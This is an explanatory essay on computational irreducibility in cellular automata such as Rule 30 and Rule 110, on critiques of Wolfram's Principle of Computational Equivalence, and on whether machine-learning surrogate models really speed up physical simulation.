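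This limits universal machines, which can run any program supplied as part of the input. A much faster replacement for a universal machine would speed up every program, including the one for D, so Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine on all inputs by more than a factor of about log² n.

Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal. Against a regular background, Rule 110 produces localised structures that drift at different speeds and change when they collide. Cook worked out how to arrange a starting row so that the collisions carry out the steps of a simple programming system that can run any program. But the number of rows his construction needed grew exponentially with the number of steps in the program, so even an enormous shortcut for Rule 110 might not have made any ordinary program faster.

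Turlough Neary and Damien Woods closed this gap in 2006 by showing that the number of rows need only grow as a power of the number of steps. The work of jumping n rows ahead in Rule 90 depends on the length of the starting row and the number of digits in n, rather than on n itself. If Rule 110 had a method like that for every starting row, a problem that needs 2ᴸ steps for an input of length L could be solved in a number of steps that is only a power of L. This would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. So no general method of jumping far ahead exists for Rule 110, though a method that cut the work from n² to, say, n^1.5 remains possible.

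A parallel computer with one processor per cell can run a million rows in a million ticks, but for Rule 90 it needs only seven, one for each jump. P is the class of problems that a single processor can solve in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size. NC is the class that can be solved in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size, using a number of processors that may grow as a power of the size. Neary and Woods also concluded that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that if this problem is in NC, so is every problem in P.

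A very fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would make P equal to NC. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but no one has proved it, so such a method has not been ruled out. Even if P and NC do differ, P-completeness excludes only very fast methods, and parallel hardware might still cut a million ticks to a few thousand.

### Every starting row, or just one?

All these results concern methods that must work for every starting row. Wolfram points out that universality means some starting rows carry out a given computation, but implies nothing about any particular row.

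Rule 110 is universal, yet it has a shortcut when started from a single 1. The first rows look irregular, and Zwirn and Delahaye chose the rule, with this start in mind, as a candidate for having no shortcut. But Wolfram reported in *A New Kind of Science* that after 2,780 steps only one of the localised structures is left, and the behaviour then repeats every 240 steps. From that point on, anyone can write down later rows by extending the repeating parts.

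Some researchers have looked for shortcuts by experiment. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines of a certain small size on 21 inputs each and stopped any run that reached 1,000 steps. They selected 1,684 machines with unfinished runs and used a formula-finding program to try to predict the missing results from the finished ones. After some improvements, the program failed for only eight machines, one of which needed 894,481,409 steps.

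The experiment suggests, unsurprisingly, that most tiny programs are easy to predict. It does not show that the eight are irreducible, because their outputs grew so fast that the formula-finder may have been unable to handle them. The way the program read the outputs also mattered. One machine's outputs look mildly complicated in decimal (1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42) but follow a simple pattern in binary (1, 10, 101, 1010, 10101, 101010). In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram has since also proposed an empirical approach, and he calls the general question of whether a program has a faster equivalent "fiendishly difficult".

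### The Rule 30 prizes

Of the six candidates, only Rule 30 remains. Wolfram has offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about its centre column, the sequence of values that the middle cell takes when the automaton starts from a single 1. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

**Does the column ever become periodic?** A simulation of a billion steps shows no repetition, but the column could still start repeating later. In another automaton described by Wolfram, the centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays constant for at least a million.

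Proofs about this question use the fact that Rule 30 can also be run sideways. A new cell is 1 if either the left cell is 1 or at least one of the other two is, but not both. So if you know a cell, its right neighbour and its next value, you can work out its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. In 1986 Erica Jen used this property to prove that at most one column in the whole pattern can become periodic, though that column could still be the centre one.

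Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest kind of periodicity, a column that eventually stops changing. If a column stayed 0 from a certain row on, working sideways from it shows that the left half of that row would have to contain 1s and 0s that alternate without end. But a row that grew from a single 1 contains only finitely many 1s. A column that stayed 1 would force the column to its left to stay 0, which is impossible for the same reason. Condrey credits Jen with the result for columns of 1s. The paper is a preprint, and its computer-checked proof covers only part of the argument. The paper leaves open every longer period, even a simple alternation of 0 and 1.

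**Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?** Wolfram counted 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros in the first billion cells. The excess of 50,076 ones is unremarkable, at about 1.6 times the typical excess in a billion coin tosses. Every possible block of up to 22 digits appears within the first 59 million cells.

If each cell in the starting row is set by a coin toss, it is easy to prove that the centre cell in row n is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because flipping the starting cell n places to the left of the centre always flips it. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) reaches the same result through a lemma that is false as stated, because it does not require the two quantities it combines to be independent. The paper correctly warns that the result has no bearing on the centre column that grows from a single 1.

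**Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of work?** This question comes closest to irreducibility, but the match is poor. Simulation takes about n²/2 cell updates, as it does for Rule 110. Even if the fastest method took only about n steps, which would be a large shortcut, the answer to Wolfram's question would still be yes. He admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Wolfram has tried statistical tests, neural networks and systematic searches through simple programs, and none detected any regularity in Rule 30's centre column. For years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one small class of shortcuts. Some irregular-looking sequences can be produced by a machine with a handful of internal states that reads the binary digits of n one by one and then gives the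 nth term. The paper shows that a machine of this kind that reads the lowest digit first would need at least 8,191 states to produce the centre column.

None of this rules out a faster method. Mathematicians used to assume that finding a digit of π meant calculating all the digits before it, until Simon Plouffe discovered in 1995 how to find a binary digit on its own, though his method still takes at least about n steps to find the nth digit. Finding cell one million of Rule 30 by simulation takes 500 billion updates, while the only lower limit that Wolfram can point to is the roughly 20 steps needed to read the number one million.

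## Does irreducibility in simple programs show that nature has no shortcuts?

Nobody has proved that even Rule 30 lacks a shortcut, yet Wolfram believes that most complicated processes in nature lack one. He extends the idea from simple programs to nature with a claim he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple "can be viewed as computations of ...".

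### From the principle to irreducible nature

Wolfram's argument has four premises:

1. Every process is a kind of computation. A river turns its present state into later ones, much as a program turns input into output.
2. Computations have a highest level of sophistication. Brains and computers cannot exceed it, because they are physical processes too.
3. Almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches that level.
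4. Anyone who wants to predict a system in general must outrun it, and this takes more sophisticated computations than the system itself performs.

Wolfram concludes that processes that are not obviously simple are irreducible, because no general method can predict them. By "obviously simple" he means behaviour that repeats or is nested, like the triangles within triangles that Rule 90 produces. The best evidence that a system has reached the highest level of computational sophistication is universality.

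The premise that equally sophisticated processes cannot outrun each other is the weakest, because sophistication describes what a machine can compute, not how fast. Suppose one universal computer adds two numbers of about a trillion by counting up one at a time, and another adds them column by column. Both can run any program, but the first needs a trillion steps and the second about thirteen. So two processes can be equally sophisticated while one is a shortcut for the other. The time hierarchy theorem does limit speed, but only for methods that must work on every input. Rule 110, for example, is universal but has a shortcut when it starts from a single 1.

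No one has established that almost every complicated process is universal. Wolfram concedes that even a long list of universal systems would not prove the full principle, and he says only that he "strongly" suspects most complex behaviour in nature is irreducible. He recalls that the idea first came to him when he tried for a long time to find a formula for Rule 30 and failed, but one person's failure to find a formula is weak evidence that none exists.

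### What the critics object to

In his 2002 *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regarded the principle as expressing the conventional wisdom in his field. His stronger objection was that Rule 110 can run any program only if someone first encodes the program in an extremely complicated starting row. He wanted to see a very short program that solves a problem of interest, such as multiplying matrices, from an ordinary input, and he found none in the book. He also complained that Rule 110 ran programs exponentially slowly, which was fair until Neary and Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006.

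Shalizi also argues, in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, that although two universal machines can imitate each other, it doesn't follow that Rule 110 is as complex as anything in the universe. He is openly hostile to Wolfram, whose company's lawyers once threatened to sue him and his co-authors over a citation. But his objection doesn't depend on that dispute, and it seems right.

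Wolfram had tried to answer the problem of inputs in advance. He argued that a system with a simple start often produces, somewhere in its pattern, the blocks of cells that correspond to essentially every other start, so the program would appear without anyone having to write it. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, replies that for Rule 110 the chance of this is practically zero. Rule 110's behaviour supports him. From a single 1 it eventually repeats, so most blocks never appear. A random starting row does no better in practice. A program that needs 1,000 particular cells has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of lying at any given place, so the nearest copy would typically be about 10³⁰¹ cells away.

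The mathematician Lawrence Gray, in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*, complains that Wolfram leaves "obviously simple" almost undefined and judges it largely by looking at pictures. Wolfram's book shows a two-dimensional automaton whose growing shape looks like a circle after 400 steps. When Gray ran the same rule from a different small seed, the shape grew as a disc for about 2,700 steps, then put out a spike on one side that became an apparently permanent peak. Wolfram's seed had produced no peak after 10,000 steps, but Gray expects one eventually.

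The other difficulty Gray raises, sensitivity to random errors, matters more for nature, where heat and vibration disturb everything. In the Game of Life, changing one cell at random often wrecks an elaborate computation. The mathematician Peter Gács has built automata that compute correctly despite sparse random errors, but his one-dimensional example is very intricate and its proof takes more than 200 pages. Natural processes would need this robustness to run arbitrary programs, and Gray doubts that simple systems have it.

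These objections weaken the argument more than its conclusion. A process could lack a shortcut without being programmable, and Rule 30 may be an example. But then the argument for its irreducibility would have to rest on something other than universality.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram thinks that some "superficial" reducibility often remains in complicated systems, so parts of their behavior can still be predicted, and he writes of pockets of reducibility within irreducible systems. The left edge of Rule 30's pattern, for instance, is quite regular. Wolfram says that traditional theory can deal well with whatever aspects of a system are simple enough, but that nobody can know in advance how far those aspects extend.

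Wolfram and critics such as Sornette agree that some rough questions about complicated systems are easy to answer, but they disagree about how many, and whether these include the ones people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* by trying to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest automata.

They grouped cells into blocks of N and assigned each block a single rough value. If x is a starting row, A is the original rule and C is the coarse-graining, they looked for a rule B on the rough values such that

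C(Aᴺ(x)) = B(C(x)) for every x

Aᴺ means N ticks of A, so running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring the starting state and running the rough system. If two starting states look alike after blurring but lead to different rough outcomes, no such B exists for that choice of blocks.

Rule 146 passes the test, although its pattern looks random. A new cell is 1 if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. To check the result by hand, we can group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if all its cells are 1. Two neighbouring 1s can come from either 1111 or 1001, but three can come only from 11111. By the same reasoning, five 1s need seven in the row before, and seven need nine. So a block is all 1s after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were all 1s at the start. The blocks therefore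 update every three steps by Rule 128, which is trivial to predict because a cell is 1 only if all three cells above it are 1.

The forecast is correct even though it discards information that affects the detailed pattern. Changing a cell in Rule 146 can alter the pattern over an ever wider region, but the rough forecast stays the same as long as no solid block appears or disappears.

The rough rule also predicts little. In a random row, one block in eight is solid. A block is solid after 15 ticks only if eleven neighbouring blocks were solid at the start, which happens about once in 8.6 billion places. The rule therefore predicts that solid blocks soon vanish almost everywhere, but it gives no information about the irregular pattern that remains.

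Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. They could try every two-valued coarse-graining only for blocks of up to four cells, because there are 65,534 for four cells and more than four billion for five. A second search method, which merged as few block states as possible, reached somewhat larger blocks. They suspect that with more computing power they could find coarse-grainings for the other 16 rules.

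The headline number is less impressive than it sounds, because a coarse-graining need not be informative or easy to predict. The simple coarse-graining found for Rule 110, which is universal, carries almost no information. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so if a block of five cells counts as 1 only when it matches that pattern, every block counts as 0 after the initial state. This proves that a universal system can have a predictable rough description, but all we learn from this one is that a single pattern never occurs.

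Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. It is a universal automaton with 14 possible values per cell. It reduces to a four-valued rule in which every cell keeps its value, and this rule correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, the original design left part of the automaton's table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with the instruction to copy the old value, which must have helped the reduction.

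They also argue that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. When they tested 10,000 random rules at a time, the share with at least one impossible block approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew, but impossible blocks give coarse-grainings of the 01010 kind. Another test excluded most such cases by requiring half of the possible cell values to count as 1 and half as 0. The success rate still approached 100 per cent for rules whose tables had very short descriptions, as the tables for large blocks do. They present the connection between short descriptions and coarse-graining as a conjecture with numerical support.

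The experiment requires the rough rule to be exactly right for every possible starting state, which is stricter than anything a physicist would demand. The gas law, for example, is only approximately right, and only for typical arrangements of molecules. Nature may therefore have many more useful coarse descriptions than the experiment suggests, but the experiment cannot show that it does. Sornette cites the experiment to support the view that irreducibility is not absolute, but can draw only a modest conclusion from it.

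### Computers made of moving particles

Some mathematicians have tried to link computation to physics more directly by designing physical systems that compute. The American physicist Cristopher Moore started this work in 1990 with an idealised pinball machine that is universal, meaning it can run any program. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so none can decide for every starting position whether a ball in Moore's machine will ever reach a certain region, even if that position is known exactly.

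The trick is to store a computer's memory in the digits of a position. Suppose that a Turing machine's tape holds 0s and 1s. Write the symbols to the right of the reading head as the binary digits of a coordinate x, and those to the left as the digits of y. When the head moves one place to the right, the leading digit of x crosses over and becomes the leading digit of y:

x → 2x − d

y → (y + d)/2

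where d is the digit that crosses. Geometrically, the machine stretches the table to double its width and squeezes it to half its height, then cuts it and stacks the pieces. The right arrangement of curved walls can do this to the ball's position, and can change the digit under the head as the program requires.

The stretching is the same doubling as in the logistic map, and it requires the same kind of precision. A tape with n symbols on one side of the head needs a position accurate to one part in 2ⁿ. On a table a metre wide, 33 symbols require accuracy to the width of an atom, and 116 require accuracy to the Planck length. With both coordinates accurate to an atom's width, the machine has about eight bytes of memory. Undecidability requires an unlimited tape, and therefore a position with unlimited digits. With a fixed number of digits, the machine has finitely many states, so running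 it until it stops or repeats a state is enough to determine whether it halts.

Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas did something similar for fluids in 2021, constructing a steady flow in which the path of a single drifting particle carries out the steps of a universal machine. The particle's position again encodes the tape, so it needs the same unlimited precision. The fluid also has no viscosity and fills a three-dimensional sphere with a specially designed geometry. Everett (2026) notes in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I* that this line of work drew on the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that a fluid able to compute might be made to blow up.

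Everett connects chaos with the difficulty of deciding whether any of 2ⁿ possible starting points, each labelled with n binary digits, lands in a given target region after n steps. He proves that if every method of deciding this takes a time that grows exponentially with n, the system must have positive topological entropy, a measure of chaos. His theorem covers a broad class of systems, including the logistic map, but nobody has proved that the problem is this hard for any system in the class. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

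### Does noise make prediction easier?

Real systems never have unlimited precision, because small disturbances constantly reach them. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that such disturbances can make prediction easier. For some simple systems without noise, no program can compute the long-run statistics, meaning the share of time the system spends in each region. If a little random noise is added at every step, the statistics become computable, often efficiently.

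Suppose, as a simple example, that at each step noise has a 1 per cent chance of resetting the system to a completely random state. If two copies start in different states and the same noise acts on both, they are identical from the first reset onwards. Even if the system could run any program without noise, each reset erases the program. The chance of no reset within 2,000 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Calculating the probabilities of the different states for 2,000 steps, from any starting state, therefore gives the long-run statistics to about eight decimal places. Each further decimal place takes about 230 more steps.

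The theorem helps predict a system's statistics but not its state on a particular date, which noise makes harder to forecast. Its usefulness also depends on how long the initial state continues to affect the system. A laptop is a noisy physical system, and in the very long run heat would scramble its memory. But its designers have made accidental errors so rare that it runs programs reliably for years, and during those years the theorem offers no shortcut. Gács's automata can preserve a computation indefinitely despite noise, but only with unlimited space in which to spread the error correction.

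### Can a computer outrun the atmosphere?

An ordinary computer can simulate a slow process, such as a mechanical Rule 110, faster than it runs, without any shortcut. Whether a computer could do the same for the atmosphere depends entirely on the level of detail. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, or roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules. The estimates below allow 32 bits for each number. The middle row assumes half-millimetre cells, the size of the smallest eddies near the ground, throughout the lowest ten kilometres.

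| Level of description | Numbers to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity of every molecule | 6 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁴⁶ bits |
| Wind, temperature and pressure in half-millimetre cells | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10³⁰ bits |
| GraphCast's full version, on a quarter-degree grid | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10⁹ bits |

Even at one bit per silicon atom, far denser than any present memory chip, storing a molecular description of the atmosphere would take a memory nearly 200 times as heavy as the atmosphere itself. Simulating each second of weather would also involve more than 10⁵³ collisions. At one operation per collision and 10²¹ operations a second, that would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years.

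Even unlimited memory would not be enough, because the starting data cannot exist. A molecule near the ground flies for about 0.15 nanoseconds between collisions. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, its position at the end of that flight is uncertain by at least half a nanometre, more than its own width, so its next collision is already partly random. Whether the motion of the molecules is irreducible therefore makes no difference to a forecaster.

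Storing the half-millimetre description at one bit per atom would take about 300 tonnes of silicon, which is far beyond present technology but not absurd. Speed is the greater obstacle. Air moving at 3.4 metres a second crosses a cell in about 0.15 milliseconds, so the computer must update every cell some 7,000 times for each second of weather. At this level of detail, a computer making 10²¹ cell updates a second would need about 9,000 years to simulate one second of weather.

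At the level of detail forecasters use, GraphCast runs more than 14,000 times faster than the weather itself. Even if a computer also simulated thunderstorms, growing errors would still limit forecasts to two to three weeks, so chaos limits weather prediction long before a lack of computing speed does.

Irreducibility limits prediction most severely when a process starts from exactly known data, has no useful rough description and runs on the fastest hardware available. Few natural processes meet all three conditions, but a computer program can. If someone runs Rule 30 on the fastest chip in the world, and Rule 30 has no shortcut, nobody else can learn the value of the trillionth cell in its centre column before the chip computes it, unless they started earlier.

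## Can learned models replace expensive simulation?

Most people who run a simulation don't need the exact state at every step. An engineer who wants the air pressure on a car's surface has little use for the simulated air elsewhere, and may accept an error of several per cent. A surrogate model may be good enough for such uses. It is a fast, approximate model that learns from a slow simulation or from observations. Machine-learning weather models are surrogates, and researchers have built others for gas flow, seeping water and protein folding. Some of these save a great deal of computing, but the published speed-ups are often too high.

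### What a surrogate learns

Most of the slow simulations solve partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. A conventional program, or solver, divides space into a grid and time into short steps. In most solvers, the flow must cross no more than about one grid cell per step, so finer grids need shorter steps. In two dimensions, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of steps, which makes eight times the work.

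The most direct kind of surrogate, such as GraphCast, learns to predict a system's later state from its present one, then repeats the process on its own output. It saves computation by taking long time steps. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) trained a network on a two-dimensional flow. On a 64 × 64 grid, their conventional solver takes 128 steps to advance the flow by one unit of time, and the network takes one.

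Their network is a neural operator. Ordinary networks turn one fixed list of numbers into another, whereas a neural operator learns to turn one function into another, such as today's pattern of swirl into tomorrow's, and can therefore work on grids of different fineness. In the common Fourier version, each layer of the network does this:

1. Split the pattern into waves and keep only the longest ones.
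2. Multiply the strengths of these waves by learned numbers.
3. Add the waves back together.
4. Add a local term calculated from the pattern's value and slope at each point, apply a simple nonlinear function, and add the result to the layer's input.

The first three operations carry information across the whole region at once, and the fourth restores some of the fine detail lost when the short waves are dropped.

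A more cautious design keeps the conventional solver and replaces only its least accurate part. Kochkov, Smith and colleagues at Google did this in *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (2021). Their solver stores the average velocity in each cell, but it needs the velocity at the faces between cells to calculate how much momentum passes through them. A conventional solver estimates this with a fixed formula, which fails when the cells are too large to show small eddies. Kochkov and colleagues instead used a neural network to set the formula's weights separately for each face, based on the surrounding flow. The solver does everything else, so the method still conserves momentum exactly. The group also tried a second design, in which the solver takes an ordinary step on the coarse grid and a network adds a correction to the result.

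### When does training pay for itself?

A surrogate has to recover the cost of the simulations it learned from, as well as the cost of training. The number of runs needed to break even is

N = (cost of training simulations + cost of training) / (cost of a conventional run − cost of a surrogate run)

*Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) reports the timings needed to calculate when a surrogate saves time overall, for a simulation of thin gas in a cavity. Generating the training data took 2,017 seconds and training took 1,156, for a total of 3,172 (the two parts are rounded). A conventional run took 664.65 seconds and a run with the surrogate took 543.29, a saving of 121.36 seconds per run. The surrogate therefore saves time overall from the 27th run onwards (3,172 / 121.36 = 26.1).

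Running the training simulations often takes nearly all the computing time a surrogate requires. In *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), a surrogate for rough surfaces pressed together learned from 15,878 simulations and saved time only after producing about 15,893 results. A surrogate never saves time if the conventional method is already faster than the network. *KernelOnet* (2026) reports several such cases, simple linear problems that a conventional method solves in at most 0.3 milliseconds.

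The conventional run in the formula's denominator should also be the one that uses the least compute while matching the surrogate's accuracy. Surrogates are approximate, but a conventional solver can be made approximate too, by running it on a coarser grid that takes less compute.

### The eighty-fold speed-up

Kochkov and colleagues trained their learned solver on 32 simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, each on a 2048 × 2048 grid. On a 64 × 64 grid, it matched the accuracy of a conventional solver whose grid was about ten times finer in each direction. The coarser grid has 100 times fewer cells and needs ten times fewer time steps, so it takes 1,000 times fewer cell updates. The network needed 150 times as much arithmetic per step as a conventional solver on the same grid, but Google's chips do that kind of arithmetic 12.5 times faster than the arithmetic in the conventional solver,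 so each step took only 12 times as long. With 1,000 times fewer updates, each 12 times slower, the learned solver was about 80 times faster overall.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, repeated the comparison with a different conventional method, a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of smooth waves. This is very efficient for a smooth flow in a square whose opposite edges join up, as in this test. The learned solver was slightly slower than the pseudo-spectral one. It was 80 times faster than the method it was first compared with, but that method was a poor choice for the problem.

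McGreivy and Hakim, two plasma physicists, found that this was common. They collected 76 papers that claimed to solve a fluid-related equation faster or better with machine learning than with a conventional method, and judged that 60 of them, or 79 per cent, had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a rough network with a highly accurate solver. By that standard a solver can be far faster than itself, since running it on a grid ten times coarser in two dimensions makes it 1,000 times faster. Others, like Kochkov and colleagues, had chosen an inefficient conventional method. When the two physicists redid ten of the results with stronger baselines, the conventional method won seven times. Four of the ten were:

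| Problem | Published result | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (the most cited paper) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| A substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional turbulence (Kochkov and colleagues) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

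The published record also leaves out failures. Physics-informed neural networks are trained to satisfy the equation itself, and specialists know they are slower than conventional solvers. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on these networks and found that only 7 mentioned how the speeds compared. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage stated it in the abstract.

The 79 per cent figure may not hold for the problems where surrogates would be most useful. The review's coverage ended in April 2023, and it excluded weather, climate and the simplified turbulence models that engineers use for cars and aircraft. Its strongest baselines are also specialised, and a pseudo-spectral solver of this kind would not help with simulating the air around a car.

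### What have fairer tests found?

Some researchers now follow the audit's advice. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) reports a break-even count with every speed-up and times the conventional solver on as many processor cores as the solver would use in production. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) calculates break-even counts for eight networks, comparing each with a conventional run of equal accuracy on the same type of graphics processor.

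Four of the eight were physics foundation models, networks that train on many kinds of flow and then need less data to adapt to a new one. One of them, Poseidon-T, had an average error of only 0.01 per cent on a simple two-dimensional flow, using 64,000 seconds for data and training. But a full-accuracy conventional simulation of this flow takes just 0.0435 seconds, so Poseidon-T would need about 1.5 million runs to make up that time. A version that used 1,000 seconds and had an error of 0.6 per cent would need about 28,000 runs.

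Flow past a group of obstacles takes 137 seconds to simulate, and coarsening the grid quickly ruins the result. With a budget of 420,000 seconds, a surrogate needs at least about 3,070 runs (420,000/137) to break even, and most of the networks needed only a few thousand. Zhang and colleagues also found that the break-even count fell when they made each problem harder by adding dimensions, simulating a longer period or speeding up the flow, because the computing time for conventional simulation rose much faster than the time needed to run the network.

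That is encouraging, since people most want to replace the simulations that take the most computing. But the networks' errors rose as the problems got harder. A low break-even count only means that a surrogate takes less computing than an equally inaccurate simulation, and neither may be accurate enough to use. The counts are also somewhat too low, because they exclude the computation used to pretrain the foundation models and to search for good training settings.

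Bigger networks were not reliably better. Given equal budgets, Poseidon-L (629 million parameters) was less accurate than Poseidon-T (21 million) on every problem except the obstacles, although the original comparison had put Poseidon-L far ahead.

Huang and Stuart left out the computation used for training and compared only what a trained network and a conventional solver need per run. In all three of their tests, the network was much faster at low or moderate accuracy but not competitive at high accuracy. For water seeping through rock, raising the number of training simulations from 1,000 to 8,000 cut the error only from 0.92 to 0.49 per cent. At the rate they fitted, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, whereas a conventional solver needs only a finer grid to become more accurate. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) compares the two on time-dependent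 equations and reaches a less favourable verdict on neural networks.

The network did best on cars. It learned from 4,000 car shapes to predict the surface pressure directly, without calculating the airflow around the car, and its average error was 12 per cent. The conventional solver took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach about the same accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the researchers tested the solver on only six cars and measured the two errors against different reference simulations. An error of 12 per cent is large for a finished design, but the predictions may be accurate enough to rule out bad designs.

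### How long can a surrogate follow a chaotic system?

In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test of chaos that varies in space as well as time, without giving their program the equation. They used reservoir computing, in which a large network has fixed random connections and training adjusts only the weights that turn its activity into an output. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) reports that the forecast lasted eight Lyapunov times, and that a hybrid of the network and a conventional model reached twelve. Ordinary reservoirs often do worse. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026), forecasts of a small version of the equation lasted 2.4 Lyapunov times with an ordinary reservoir and 11.9 with a new design. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal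 chaos* (2025) reports forecasts of about ten Lyapunov times from several small reservoirs running in parallel.

A Lyapunov time is only the time an error takes to grow 2.7-fold, but the 2020 account makes it sound like a barrier by describing eight Lyapunov times as eight times further than earlier methods allowed. In eight Lyapunov times an error grows about 3,000-fold (e⁸), so the network's mistakes had the same effect as a starting error of roughly one part in 3,000. Someone with the equation and 16 correct digits of the starting state could forecast for about 37 Lyapunov times.

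The tests also used clean data from simulations. A surrogate can replace unknown equations, but it can't add precision that the measurements lack. If instruments measured the starting state with an error of 1 per cent, even a perfect model would fail after about 4.6 Lyapunov times.

After the forecast horizon, a good surrogate should at least keep producing typical behaviour, but many don't. An earlier paper by Pathak's group, *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017), describes one network that reproduced the equation's long-run statistics and another, with different settings, that did not. A small error can move the state outside the range of the training data. The network has not learned what happens there, so its next error tends to be larger, and the state drifts further away.

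In Huang and Stuart's two-dimensional flow, the error grew steadily at first and then, in some runs, rapidly, so a small error after one step was a poor guide to the error after 30. Training the network on two or three steps in a row helped but didn't stop the drift. Kochkov and colleagues trained theirs on 32 steps in a row, and it remained stable for tens of thousands. It stopped matching the true flow long before then, but its energy was still distributed correctly among eddies of different sizes. The conventional solver around the network probably helped, since it enforces the conservation laws at every step. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) examines another remedy, adding noise to the training data so that the network learns to correct small errors.

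### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks usually interpolate better than they extrapolate. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained small networks on part of a sine wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring. They reproduced that part fairly well but failed to continue it. How they failed depended on their activation function, so their predictions beyond the training data came largely from the design of the network.

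A network can work on flows it wasn't trained on if they resemble its training data at small scales. Kochkov and colleagues trained their solver on continuously stirred flow, and it also worked on larger regions, decaying turbulence, and flow with a higher Reynolds number. The network's output at each cell depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and small patches of these flows resemble one another even when the overall patterns differ.

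The car network had to make predictions for whole shapes. Its worst prediction was for an unusually tall car with strong pressure changes over the bonnet, and its output gave no sign that this prediction was worse than the others.

Using a surrogate to search for the best shape makes this problem worse, because the search favours designs whose performance the surrogate happens to overestimate. Suppose 1,000 cars have the same drag and a surrogate estimates it with random errors of 2 per cent. The car with the lowest estimate will typically seem about 6.5 per cent better than average, entirely because of error. Running the conventional solver on the ten best candidates would expose the mistake with little extra computation.

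A conventional solver can also check every answer. Many solvers begin with a guess and improve it until it satisfies the equation. In *NOWS* (2025), a neural operator supplies the guess. If the guess is poor, as it may be for an unfamiliar input, the solver takes longer but reaches the same accuracy. The speed-up is smaller than when a learned model replaces the solver entirely.

### Protein structure and protein motion

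Protein structure is the clearest case of a network that predicts an end state without calculating the stages that lead to it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. A physical simulation of folding moves every atom in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a protein that folds in a millisecond needs 500 billion steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape from the sequence of amino acids, usually in minutes. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, its typical error was about the width of an atom.

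No conventional method could do the job reliably, so weak baselines were not an issue. McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for other fields because the problem was unsolved, the answers could be checked, and biologists agreed that they mattered.

Protein folding is well suited to predicting the final state without simulating the path to it. Many proteins reach the same shape from almost any starting arrangement of the chain, so, unlike in a chaotic system, the end state doesn't depend on the details of the start. AlphaFold also had excellent training data. Laboratories had already determined more than 100,000 protein structures over several decades, at enormous expense. The sequences of related proteins contain further clues. For instance, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other.

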